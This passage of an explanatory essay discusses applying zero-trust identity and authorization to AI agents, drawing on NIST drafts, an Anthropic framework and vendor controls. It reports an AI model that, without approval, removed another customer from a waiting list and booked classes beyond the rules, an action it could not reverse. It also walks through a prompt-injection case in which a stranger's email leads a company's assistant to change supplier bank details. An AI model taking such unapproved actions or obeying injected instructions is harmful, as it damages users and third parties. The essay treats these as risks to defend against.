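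NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The February paper is a draft for comment and sets no requirements. They ask how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how to handle authority that a user delegates. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for later.

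Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports over 600 formal responses. In November, the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments. However, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines in September on a related topic, protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. These guidelines apply to much more than agents.

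Anthropic's own framework, *Zero Trust for AI agents* (May 2026), divides controls into three tiers (Foundation, Advanced and Optimized) according to an organisation's maturity and tolerance for risk. At the Foundation tier, ForkLog reports, each running agent should have a unique cryptographic identity, short-lived tokens and only the access someone has explicitly granted. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* adds that static API keys are no longer acceptable even at that tier. According to the framework, tools that are safe individually can also be dangerous in combination. The framework is vendor advice and doesn't bind Anthropic's customers.

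US federal agencies had deadlines for introducing zero trust on their networks. None of these documents sets one for agents.

### Who is asking, and why

Checking each request can prevent a good deal of harm, even without information about the agent's motives. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. A booking system that checked whether one customer may remove another could have refused the request, whatever the assistant's reason for making it.

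The check is much less useful when the action is sometimes legitimate. Ana's company wants its supplier records updated when a supplier really changes banks. Whether the assistant should make the change depends on why it is making it, and its identity doesn't show that.

An agent's purpose can also change between two requests. The agencies recommend that agents prove they are running the expected, unmodified code. Ana's assistant would still pass this test after reading the stranger's email, because the email changed only the model's input. Its key and token would also be unchanged. BeyondCorp could lower a laptop's trust level when it became infected, but an agent that has read a misleading email shows no comparable sign of infection.

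Employees can change their purpose too, for example by taking a bribe to misuse access they were given for their job. Companies deter this partly with the threat of dismissal or prosecution, which has no obvious effect on an agent. A stranger can also try to redirect thousands of agents with one message.

Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. A statement from the agent would be weak evidence, because it would come from the model that the stranger had misled. A record of what the agent had read before each request would be more useful. Booth and colleagues propose exploring ways to track the sources of an agent's data, and CaMeL already does something similar with its data labels. With such a record, the company could refuse any change to bank details that was based only on an email. It would then need another way to confirm real changes, such as a phone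 call to Tom.

### Will adoption be faster this time?

Zero trust should reach agents faster than it reached office networks. Bellovin's distributed firewall needed IPsec and certificates, which few organisations had. Agents can use standards that companies already rely on, such as OAuth, which lets people connect an app to their calendar without giving it their password. Many of agents' tools also run over the web, as most of Google's applications did. Vendors already offer the necessary controls. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines runtime controls with optional hardware monitoring. These announcements are evidence that the controls are available, but not that companies have turned them on.

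The main reason for doubt is that many agents start with too much access. NIST observed in its August post that early users were putting new features and immediate value ahead of security, which led to problems such as shared passwords, permanent keys and broad permissions. Google's experience with BeyondCorp suggests that such access becomes harder to remove the longer people depend on it.

Adoption will therefore probably be uneven. Within a few years, company agents that run in the cloud and reach their tools through a gateway could have their own identities and have every request checked. Agents on employees' computers will take longer, especially if they use the employees' accounts. If Ana's assistant works under her account for a year, her company will have to find out which tasks depend on that access before removing it.
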